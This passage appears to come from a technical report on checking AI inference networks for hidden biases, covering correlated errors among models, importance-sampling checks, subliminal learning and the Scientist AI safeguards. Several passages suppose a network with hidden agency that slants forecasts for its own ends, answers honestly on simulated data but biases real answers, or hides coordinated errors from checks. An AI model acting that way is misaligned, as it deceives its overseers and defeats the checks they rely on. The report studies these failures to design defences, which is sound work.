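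Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent and occurred at the same rates. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. One Virginia program failed on only 71 inputs, and the same two Irvine programs failed on all of them. If failures were independent, those three programs would have had about a 1 in 24,000 chance of ever failing together.

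About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and cosines barely change near 0° (the cosine of 0.1° is 0.9999985), so different small angles could count as equal. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also makes a line. One of these programs failed 231 times as a result. Another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

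Knight and Leveson suggested that these mistakes arose because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They did not think the specification caused them. Testing may also increase the proportion of shared faults among those that remain, because it tends to catch random slips but can miss a typical misconception.

Programs that share a fault don't necessarily fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson later found that apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs could cause failures on the same input. Auditors of an ensemble should therefore count joint failures as well as look for flaws that the networks share.

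### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They called the programming process casual and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

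In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics had meanwhile analysed 20 programs from another experiment and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

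The critics could fairly say that these were short programs written by students, but the critics' own programs were too. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this problem, and their data support that. Voting still helped a great deal, and they did not claim otherwise. Single programs failed on an average of 70 inputs in 100,000, and groups of three failed on about 4. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been about 1 in a million.

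Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification and appeared across different agents and languages.

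### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often they choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They used data from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University:

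| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of resumes and job descriptions. The differences between their ratings and human ratings were also strongly correlated.

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the regression gives an agreement rate of 60%. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the rate rises to 74%. The errors of the most accurate networks from five different companies may therefore be less independent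 than a buyer would expect.

These rates overstate how many flaws the models share. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also appear to fail together.

Shared errors make one network a weaker check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct.

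Two accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would choose the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

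Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with similarly accurate models from other developers. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

### When every model is wrong

Comparing networks in pairs cannot show how often all of them fail together. For example, two ensembles might each have three networks and face the same four equally common kinds of question. In the first ensemble, all three networks fail on the first kind, and each fails alone on one of the other three. In the second, no network fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both ensembles, each network fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter. But all three networks fail together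 on a quarter of the questions in the first ensemble and on none in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same problem. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and mistakes in the answer key would inflate the measured rate. Still, the models clearly all failed some problems for a common reason.

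Majority voting can discard correct answers given by a minority of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which supports letting any single network's warning block an answer.

The Predictor outputs probabilities, so evidence about forecasts is particularly relevant. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If n equally accurate forecasts have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

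n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth only 1.3. Part of the correlation is harmless, however. If every forecaster correctly gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, they all have the same error even though none of them made a mistake.

Chance outcomes cannot explain shared errors on questions with fixed answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. In one comparison, averaging 15 models did not reduce their overall bias, which would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9 if the models' biases had been independent. Errors were not clearly more correlated within model families than between them.

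All these measurements are of ordinary mistakes, and they show that separate development does not guarantee independence. They do not measure how often separate training runs would produce the same hidden objective.

### Convergence on the truth and on a shared flaw

Accurate networks may make similar mistakes partly because they represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

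A network represents each input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues compared networks by whether they place the same inputs close together. Suppose a vision network receives 1,000 photographs and a language model receives their captions. For each photograph and its caption, one can list the ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours by chance, so an overlap of 30% would mean the two networks organise the material in partly the same way.

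Researchers disagree about how far this convergence goes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that work suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as the space of possible correlations expands. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality, partly on the grounds that the claim is unclear.

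Convergence on true structure is harmless in an ensemble, and even useful. Five good lawn networks should all represent the fact that rain wets grass, and disagreement would be a weak warning if honest networks rarely agreed. Convergence is dangerous when the networks share a flaw, which can't be told apart from shared true structure by similarity alone.

A network that represents "true" and one that represents "asserted by knowledgeable people" will group claims the same way wherever the two properties coincide. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that methods based on correlation cannot solve it. To tell the two properties apart, researchers need cases where experts were wrong and a later measurement gave the right answer.

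Networks with similar representations can also give different answers. Late layers can add a bias, as they did in the chess network, and a comparison of early layers could miss it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A trait can also spread from one network to another through training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything other than such numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before training.

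*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises the explanation that Cloud and colleagues gave, which relies on a common starting point. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ. On a given input, this changes the output by about Jδ, where J is a matrix describing how each weight affects the output. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and δ is

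δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

which cannot be negative. Even a step on number lists therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. If the student starts from very different weights, its J differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to have the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar pattern for a useful skill. In that study, a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and students trained on its answers. A student with the same base model improved at letter counting by about 17 percentage points. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

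Other experiments found some transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student was trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. It named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. A Qwen student named it in 57% to 80% of answers. The paper also cites evidence that traits pass more easily between model families through ordinary language than through numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that transfer did not require the same starting weights, data or architecture.

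The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. It also usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the instructions before the question. A different starting point therefore seems to reduce the transfer in many cases, but it does not reliably prevent it.

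The 2025 plan for the Scientist AI uses a world model to generate training examples for the inference network. If five inference networks learned from the same world model, they might all acquire one of its biases, even from examples on unrelated topics. The experiments involved fine-tuning language models, so they do not show how likely this would be for inference networks.

### What has to differ between networks

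| What differs | What can still cause shared errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The data, architecture and objective | A full training run for each network |
| Training data | False claims that many sources repeat | Less data for each network, or collecting more |
| Architecture | The data and objective | More engineering, and perhaps a less accurate network |
| Objective | The data | Developing and checking a second training method |
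| Developer | Common data sources and methods | Paying for a second development effort |

Changing only the seed is the simplest option, but it needs full training runs. Fine-tuning copies of one base network instead would give them the same starting point, which makes subliminal transfer easiest.

Training networks on different data can remove more causes of shared error. Developers could divide 10 trillion tokens into five sets, but each network would then have only 2 trillion, and a popular false claim would probably appear in all five sets. It may be better to divide the data by source. For example, one network could learn about floods mainly from instrument readings and another from written reports. An error common in the reports would then not directly affect the first network, though each network would lose some accuracy on questions that need both sources.

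The evidence that changing the architecture reduces shared errors is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models with different architectures shared somewhat fewer wrong answers, but *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 models for images and text, from eight families, had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the training objective, although it may matter most for hidden agency. Training a network to predict what experts write rewards learning what they would assert instead of what is true, while training it to predict the next reading of a river gauge does not. Training on gauge readings would still have to be consequence-invariant.

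Using different developers changes several of these things at once, but developers often make similar choices. Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis that every common fault involved programs from both universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions cost around N times as much as one. AI agents have now made extra programs cheap to write, but training extra networks is still expensive.

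Developers also cannot confirm by testing that the errors are fully independent. To show with 95% confidence that the joint error rate is below one in 10 billion, they would need about 30 billion test queries without a joint error. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes the same objection to claims that separately written programs fail independently at extremely low rates. A joint error rate of one in 1,000 is much easier to detect, since 10,000 test queries should produce about ten joint errors.

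Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for causes that could make several components fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs differ. Developers of an ensemble could similarly collect the queries on which several networks fail, trace the errors to a source or training method, and retrain at least one network without it. This requires queries with known answers, so it would miss errors that also appear in the answer key.

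## A gravitational-wave network checked against a separate likelihood

The check on a network does not have to be another network. Sometimes people can calculate how probable each hypothesis makes the data, and ordinary code can then score whatever the network proposes. For the lawn, the correct probability of rain after seeing wet grass is 0.71. Suppose an inference network overstates it as 0.95. Out of 1,000 hypotheses drawn from this network, about 950 are "rain" and 50 are "no rain". Code gives each draw a weight:

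weight = (prior × likelihood) / (probability the network gave the hypothesis)

Each draw of rain has a weight of 0.5 × 0.916 / 0.95 ≈ 0.482, and each draw of no rain has a weight of 0.5 × 0.378 / 0.05 = 3.78. The 950 draws of rain have a total weight of 458 and the other 50 have a total weight of 189, so rain's share is 458/647 ≈ 0.71. This method, called importance sampling, has removed the network's bias. It works the same way whether the bias was a habit or served a hidden aim.

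The average weight, 0.647, estimates the total evidence, which is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. Here, the total evidence is the overall probability of wet grass.

Unequal weights make the draws less informative. The effective sample size says how many draws from the true posterior would be about as useful:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the biased lawn network, n_eff is about 448. Dividing that by the number of draws gives a sample efficiency of 45%. A perfect network would give every draw the same weight and have an efficiency of 100%. If a single draw had nearly all the weight, n_eff would be close to 1.

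### Forty-two black-hole mergers

Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, used these weights to check a network called DINGO. Merging black holes send out gravitational waves, which detectors on Earth record as a faint signal in heavy noise. DINGO learned from simulated mergers to turn such a recording into a probability distribution over 15 properties of the source, including the two masses, spins, distance and position in the sky.

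Each draw from this distribution is a complete proposal for what merged and where. A physics program simulates the wave that the proposed merger would produce, then calculates how probable the recording would be if it contained only that wave and detector noise. This probability is the likelihood, and calculating it does not use the network's weights.

The team analysed 42 mergers observed by LIGO and Virgo, with 100,000 proposals for each. They did this with two models of the waveform, one of which takes much longer to run:

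| Waveform model | Median efficiency | Time per event, with weights | Time per event with a standard sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMRPhenomXPHM | 10.9% | Usually under 1 hour | About a week, in two reference runs |
| SEOBNRv4PHM | 4.4% | About 10 hours | Several months, as an estimate |

The times that include weighting are for one GPU and 64 CPU cores. Nearly all of that time goes into simulating waveforms, and the network's uncorrected answer is usually ready in under a minute. Many processors can score the proposals at once because the proposals don't depend on one another, whereas a standard sampler has to take its steps in order.

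The correction also improved accuracy. For one merger, GW151012, the researchers compared each property's distribution with a standard sampler's, on a measure where differences of up to 2 count as negligible. The network's largest difference was 53.4, and the weights reduced it to 2.2. Two standard programs differed from each other by up to 4.1.

DINGO had trouble inferring the phase of the wave and often returned the prior, as if the recording contained no information about the phase. The team therefore also used the likelihood to calculate the phase on a grid of 5,001 values, replacing the network's answer.

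### Failures that the weights exposed

Ten of the 42 mergers had an efficiency below 1% with at least one waveform model, and two of those ten were below 1% with both. The recording of one of the two, GW200129, contains a burst of non-astronomical noise, and neither waveform model may describe the event well. The other, GW200322, may be a random fluctuation rather than a merger. In a separate test on a recording that contained a noise burst but no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%.

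Dax and colleagues also constructed data to make the network fail. They started with random noise and adjusted it in 400 steps until a simpler version of DINGO gave almost the same answer for it as for GW150914, a real merger. The altered noise looked different from the real recording. The efficiency was 1.48% for the real data and 0.006% for the altered noise, so the weights revealed an error that was not apparent from the network's answer.

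A low efficiency alone does not identify the cause, which may be bad data, an unusual source, or masses at the edge of the training range. The answer may still be usable, because small errors spread over 15 properties can lower the efficiency while the distribution for each property stays accurate.

The check is also only partly independent, because DINGO was trained on simulations that used the same waveform and noise models as the likelihood. If those models leave out a physical effect, the network can agree with the likelihood perfectly and both can be wrong. The likelihood does not, however, share the network's approximation error, including any bias that training put in the weights.

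### Later uses

Astronomers now use the method routinely. *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026) used DINGO for most of the events in a catalogue study. Generating the proposals took minutes, and computing the weights took hours. The paper's claim that the weighted result matches the true posterior assumes Gaussian noise. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) describes a version that adapts to different analysis settings and finishes in five to ten minutes.

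Efficiency can vary greatly between signals. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested the method on simulated signals for a planned detector in space. In three cases the efficiencies were 50%, 12% and 0.05%. With 20,000 proposals, the 0.05% case had an effective sample size of 10.

Importance weights sometimes reveal a failure that they cannot correct. In *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025), a network trained only on ordinary signals was given one distorted by the gravity of an object between the source and Earth. The efficiency fell to about 0.0001% and the effective sample size to 1, a clear warning that the network had failed. But a single draw carried essentially all the weight, so the corrected posterior and the evidence estimate were both unreliable.

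### A hypothesis that the sampler never proposes

All of these failures involve proposals that fit the data badly. The weights may not reveal when a good hypothesis is missing from the proposals.

Suppose three hypotheses could explain an order for a chemical. A school needs it (posterior probability 0.5), a paint factory needs it (0.3), or someone wants to make a poison (0.2). Let the total evidence be 0.01, so that prior times likelihood is 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002. A sampler never proposes the poisoner but has the other two in the right ratio, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375:

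| Hypothesis | Prior × likelihood | Sampler's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0.005 | 0.625 | 0.008 |
| Factory | 0.003 | 0.375 | 0.008 |
| Poisoner | 0.002 | 0 | Never calculated |

Every draw has the same weight, so the efficiency is 100%, although a fifth of the probability is missing. Dax and colleagues calculate the statistical error of the log evidence as √((1 − ε)/(nε)), where ε is the efficiency and n is the number of draws, so the error here is exactly zero. A Guardrail that relied on this sampler would put the probability of a poisoning at zero.

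If the sampler proposes the poisoner once in 1,000 draws, the result depends on the number of draws. A set of 100 draws will usually contain no poisoner, and the efficiency then looks perfect. A set of 10,000 contains about ten, each with a weight of 2, and the efficiency drops to about 2.5%. The estimate with the lower efficiency is better because it gives the poisoner the right share of the weight. Dax and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the estimated evidence stabilizes as the number of draws grows, but this doesn't help if the sampler has zero probability of proposing the poisoner.

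An outside estimate of the total evidence would expose the shortfall, since the sampler's estimate is 0.008 and the true figure is 0.01. The gravitational-wave study made this comparison. For GW151012, the standard program Bilby estimated the natural logarithm of the evidence at −16412.73 ± 0.09, while the weighted network's estimate was −16412.88 ± 0.01. If this 0.15 difference had been real, the network would have missed about 14% of the probability.

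To check whether the network had missed anything important, the researchers fitted a separate distribution to about a million samples from Bilby, then drew from it and weighted the draws. The new estimate was −16412.89, which suggests that it had not. They caution that this test was not fully independent. It also took a lot of computing time, with 50 runs that each took about a day on 10 processors.

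Training can make such omissions less likely. DINGO is trained with the same kind of penalty as the lawn network, −log q for the hypothesis that was true in the simulation, which becomes infinite if q is zero. The network therefore learns to err toward proposals that are too broad rather than too narrow. *Fortifying gravitational-wave population inference with normalizing flows* (2026) also recommends broad proposals, because they avoid extremely large weights, though they lower efficiency somewhat. If a tenth of the proposals in the chemical example were spread evenly over all three hypotheses, the efficiency would be 54% and the answer would be right. But this only works if someone has already included the poisoner among the hypotheses. A network can cover the known range of masses for two black holes, but no one can list every explanation that a sentence could express.

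### The trajectory-balance equation

GFlowNets, the samplers that Hu and colleagues used for lines of reasoning, learn to propose each object in proportion to a score. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, gave them a training equation that also serves as a check. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example by adding one statement at a time to a theory, and different routes can lead to the same theory. For every route to an object x, a correct sampler satisfies

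Z × P(route) = R(x) × B(route given x)

Here P is the probability that the sampler takes the route, R is the score, and Z is the sum of the scores of all objects. B divides an object's probability among the routes that lead to it. If a theory should have a probability of 0.2 and the sampler can add its two statements in either order, an even split gives each order a probability of 0.1.

The residual is the logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right. Training adjusts the sampler, B and an estimate of Z to bring the squared residual to zero. A positive residual means that the sampler takes this route too often for its score or that the estimate of Z is too high, but one residual isn't enough to tell which. If residuals differ between objects, no single value of Z can remove them all, so the sampler or B must be wrong somewhere.

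When each object has only one route, B is 1. If the score is also prior times likelihood, Z is the total evidence and the equation requires every importance weight to equal Z. The equation can therefore fail to detect an omitted hypothesis, just as the weights can. With Z at 0.008, the sampler that omits the poisoner has a residual of zero for the school and the factory. With the correct Z of 0.01, both residuals are log 1.25, or about 0.22, which shows that the sampler gives these two hypotheses too much probability and must be omitting another.

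Whitammer and colleagues prove that the sampler is correct if the residual is zero on every complete route. Training covers only the routes it samples, so the guarantee also requires that every route have some chance of being sampled. In practice, the routes usually come from the sampler itself or a more random version of it, so a sampler that almost never proposes the poisoner may get almost no training on that mistake.

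A zero residual is also no evidence that the score is right. If the poisoner's score is half what it should be, a perfectly trained GFlowNet will propose the poisoner in proportion to that low score.

### Simulation-based calibration

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes another check, which uses cases where the true value is known. The tester draws that value from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the inference method on those data, and counts how many of the resulting posterior draws fall below the true value.

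Suppose a simulated black hole has a mass of 30 solar masses, and four of the network's nine draws are below 30. The rank is then 4. Over 1,000 simulations, each rank from 0 to 9 should occur about 100 times. If the network is too confident, the true mass will too often fall outside the range of the nine draws, and ranks 0 and 9 will be too common.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026) notes that this usually takes hundreds of runs, which is hard for slow methods and routine for a trained network. A thousand runs would take under six hours at 20 seconds each, but 19 years with a sampler that needs a week per run.

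Calibration can reveal a missing hypothesis because the simulator sets the true values. If it simulates orders from poisoners, the network will be wrong every time, and the ranks will show this as long as the poisoner has its own value on the scale. But a network that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior can also pass, because the true value is then just another draw from the same distribution and every rank is equally likely. DINGO's treatment of the phase could have passed for this reason, but a drop in the efficiency of the importance weights revealed the problem. Because some bad posteriors pass the rank test, *Is cosmic birefringence due to dark energy or dark matter?* (2026) adds a second test that compares the posterior draws with randomly chosen reference points.

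The result is also an average over simulated cases. If a network fails on a kind of data that appears once in 10,000 cases, a test with 1,000 simulations will usually miss it. A network with hidden agency could also answer correctly on data that look simulated and bias its answers on real data.

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, focus the test on the region around the observed data, where an error would matter. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, their version draws values from the posterior for the real data and simulates new data from each. It then repeats the inference on the real and simulated data together and checks whether the old and new posteriors agree as they should. However, the simulated truths now come from the method under test. If the network never proposes the poisoner, the test will never simulate one either, so the original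 version is better at finding that omission.

### Self-consistency losses

Researchers can also build the check into training. Bayes' rule implies that

prior × likelihood / posterior = total evidence

for every hypothesis, so the left side must be the same number whichever hypothesis one puts in. A self-consistency loss calculates it for several hypotheses and penalizes the network for any variation. *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) argues that this gives the network information about hypotheses that its simulated examples do not cover.

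Computing the self-consistency loss doesn't require knowing which hypothesis is true, so it can use real data without labels. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) tested this on a simple problem in which the training simulations centred on zero. When the observed average was 2 or more, the ordinary network's answer wrongly showed no uncertainty. A network also trained with the self-consistency loss stayed accurate even when the observed average was above 3, far outside all its training data.

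*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes these losses as strictly proper, which means that only the true posterior gets the best score. This holds only if the likelihood is correct. When the likelihood has no formula, the methods allow a network to learn it, but the learned likelihood and the learned posterior can then be consistent with each other and both be wrong.

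In the lawn example, suppose a network halves the likelihood of wet grass after rain, from 0.916 to 0.458, and adjusts its posterior to match, so that the probability of rain falls from 0.71 to 0.55. The prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, is 0.5 × 0.458 / 0.548 for rain and 0.5 × 0.378 / 0.452 for no rain. Both equal 0.418, so the self-consistency loss is zero. Importance weights that used the same false likelihood would also be equal, with an efficiency of 100%.

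### When the inference network supplies the likelihood

The Scientist AI could face this problem because no physics program can calculate how probable most data are under most theories. A theory about floods and a newspaper report of a flood each describe only a few features of the world. Calculating the likelihood of the report under the theory requires averaging over everything that neither describes. The 2025 plan therefore allows the inference machine to estimate the likelihoods that the system uses to evaluate theories.

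This creates a loop in which the world model's theories generate synthetic examples, the examples train the inference machine, and the inference machine's likelihoods help determine which theories survive. If the inference machine understates how well a theory explains the data, that theory will produce fewer examples, and the inference machine will have less opportunity to correct the mistake. In DINGO, by contrast, the likelihood does not depend on how well the network performs.

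In the 2026 design, the Predictor's judgments of the Explainer's statements can reveal that an explanation is missing, whereas the weights in the chemical example only compare the proposals with one another. If the Explainer suggests only the school and the factory, an honest Predictor gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Since the three explanations exclude one another, the remaining 0.2 shows that one is missing, even though nobody has named the poisoner.

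The advantage disappears if the Predictor raises those figures to 0.625 and 0.375. If the Explainer and Predictor have completely separate weights, hiding the poisoner this way would take two matching errors, one in the proposals and one in the probabilities. If they share weights, one rule could produce both errors.

Even with separate weights, two networks that learned from the same reports can make the same error about who buys the chemical, just as separately developed language models often make the same mistake. Under this design, the two parts can also come to depend on each other in training, because the Predictor learns about unobserved causes partly by judging the statements that the Explainer proposes. It may therefore get little practice on the kinds of statement that the Explainer leaves out.

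Bengio and colleagues answer that training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, which is a good argument against incoherent explanations. For example, if a poisoner would usually succeed, a Predictor is inconsistent when it puts the probability that there is a poisoner at 0.2 but the overall probability of poisoning at 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues require their objective to have the true posterior as its only minimum, so it must penalize even errors that are consistent with the network's other probabilities. This is easy in the lawn example if records show whether it rained. Giving rain a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.71 then raises the network's average loss on wet mornings by about 0.05 nats, even if its other probabilities agree with the error. But Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions among the things that nobody can observe directly. Records may never settle whether a buyer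 planned a poisoning, so training can correct a false estimate only through its effect on predictions about things that people do record. The paper leaves open how strongly a practical objective would penalize such an error.

An outside likelihood would also make it harder for an optimizer in the Predictor's weights to keep hiding coordinated errors behind coherent explanations, because the same weights would no longer control both the answer and its test.

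### The cost of an outside estimator

The number of proposals an outside estimator must score is the desired effective sample size divided by the efficiency. For 5,000 effective samples, DINGO needs about 46,000 proposals at an efficiency of 10.9% and 10 million at 0.05%. The study of distorted signals estimated between 680,000 and 8.3 million likelihood calculations per event, even with a network trained for such signals. Computers can do this for black holes, but a human estimator who took one minute per proposal would need about 770 hours to score 46,000 proposals for a single question.

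A second network would be faster, but developers would have to train it without the first network's weights and, as far as possible, on different data. It would also need to be nearly as capable as the first, because importance sampling moves the answer towards the one implied by the estimator's likelihood. Suppose the lawn network correctly answers 0.71, but a weaker estimator puts the likelihood of wet grass after rain at 0.70 instead of 0.916. The importance weights would then change the correct answer to 0.65. If developers trust both networks equally, withholding the answer when the two disagree is safer than letting one correct the other.

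Physical models can still check part of a question. To estimate the chance that a dam will fail, engineers can calculate the probability of the recorded water pressures under each hypothesis about a crack. They can't calculate in the same way whether the operators will open the gates in time. The Scaffold could use the engineers' likelihood for the crack and the Predictor's estimate for the operators, but a hidden bias in the Predictor could then still distort the estimate for the operators. If the chance of a dangerous crack is 0.3 and the operators would fail to respond half the time, the risk is 0.15. A Predictor that reports 0.05 instead of 0.5 for the operators lowers the estimated risk to 0.015, and the physical model can't reveal the error because it covers only the crack.

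## The 2026 safety argument, and whether constraints remove hidden agency

An outside likelihood can correct a bias without showing whether the bias was a habit or served an aim. The correction therefore leaves open whether a constraint removes hidden agency, meaning any process inside the network that selects answers for their effects. The constraint may instead leave that process in place with too little memory, computation or bandwidth to achieve much.

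The difference matters when the system changes. Suppose the network that slants its forecasts to make a reservoir overflow can only choose among eight release schedules that the managers have approved. It can do little harm, but the aim is still in its weights. If the managers later let it write its own schedules, it would immediately become dangerous again. A network that never had the aim would not become dangerous in this way.

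LawZero hopes that constraints can remove hidden agency. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that training starts from a random network, which has no coherent goals, and moves it towards an idealized scientist with no preferences, so the difficulty is keeping the network from acquiring a goal during training. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives the most detailed case that this is possible.

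### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for making a forecast come true. In an example adapted from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a footballer could do this by predicting defeat and then playing badly. The objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not favour a network because of the consequences of its answers, whether real, predicted or desired.

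Suppose developers save ten versions of a flood forecaster. They are allowed to keep the version that best fits the fixed dataset. They must not publish forecasts from all ten for a month and keep the version whose forecasts came true most often, because that could favour a version that influenced events. They also must not train the network to reduce the errors it expects to make after deployment. Bengio (2025) warned in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a network trained this way could bias its predictions so that engineers would give it more computing power.

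Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, which uses symmetry. Take every possible future and swap the two results of a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, leaving the past unchanged. The swapped futures are as probable as the originals, so an honest posterior treats them alike. Let σ be a swap of this kind, and let σQ be the Predictor that answers each query as Q would answer the swapped query. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such swap,

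ν(σQ′ | σQ) = ν(Q′ | Q)

where ν(Q′ | Q) is the probability that a training step turns Q into Q′. The objective must also give Q and σQ the same score. A reward for making the coin land heads would break the rule, because the swap would turn it into a reward for tails.

The requirement applies to training, and the resulting network may still be lopsided. A random network makes asymmetric errors from the start, and finite training will not remove them all. If neither training nor the random choice of starting network favors heads or tails, the resulting network is exactly as likely to push towards heads as towards tails. The protection improves with the number of equivalent outcomes. In a lottery with 1,000 equally probable numbers, the chance of getting a network that steers towards a given number is at most 1 in 1,000.

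Many harms have no such counterpart. A flood with a 1% chance cannot be swapped with "no flood", because their probabilities differ. The definition also does not restrict anything the past already determines, and developers would find it hard to certify from a network's answers that the network meets it. Bengio and colleagues argue that an explicit reward for consequences would violate the symmetry, but they leave for later research exactly how their practical rule relates to the mathematical one.

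### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

The Scaffold does take consequences into account, through the Guardrail. The rule uses log-odds, which for a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Let H be a harmful event that the designers have specified. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold gets two probabilities of H from the Predictor and calculates

increase = log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld)

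It counts a negative result as zero, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α.

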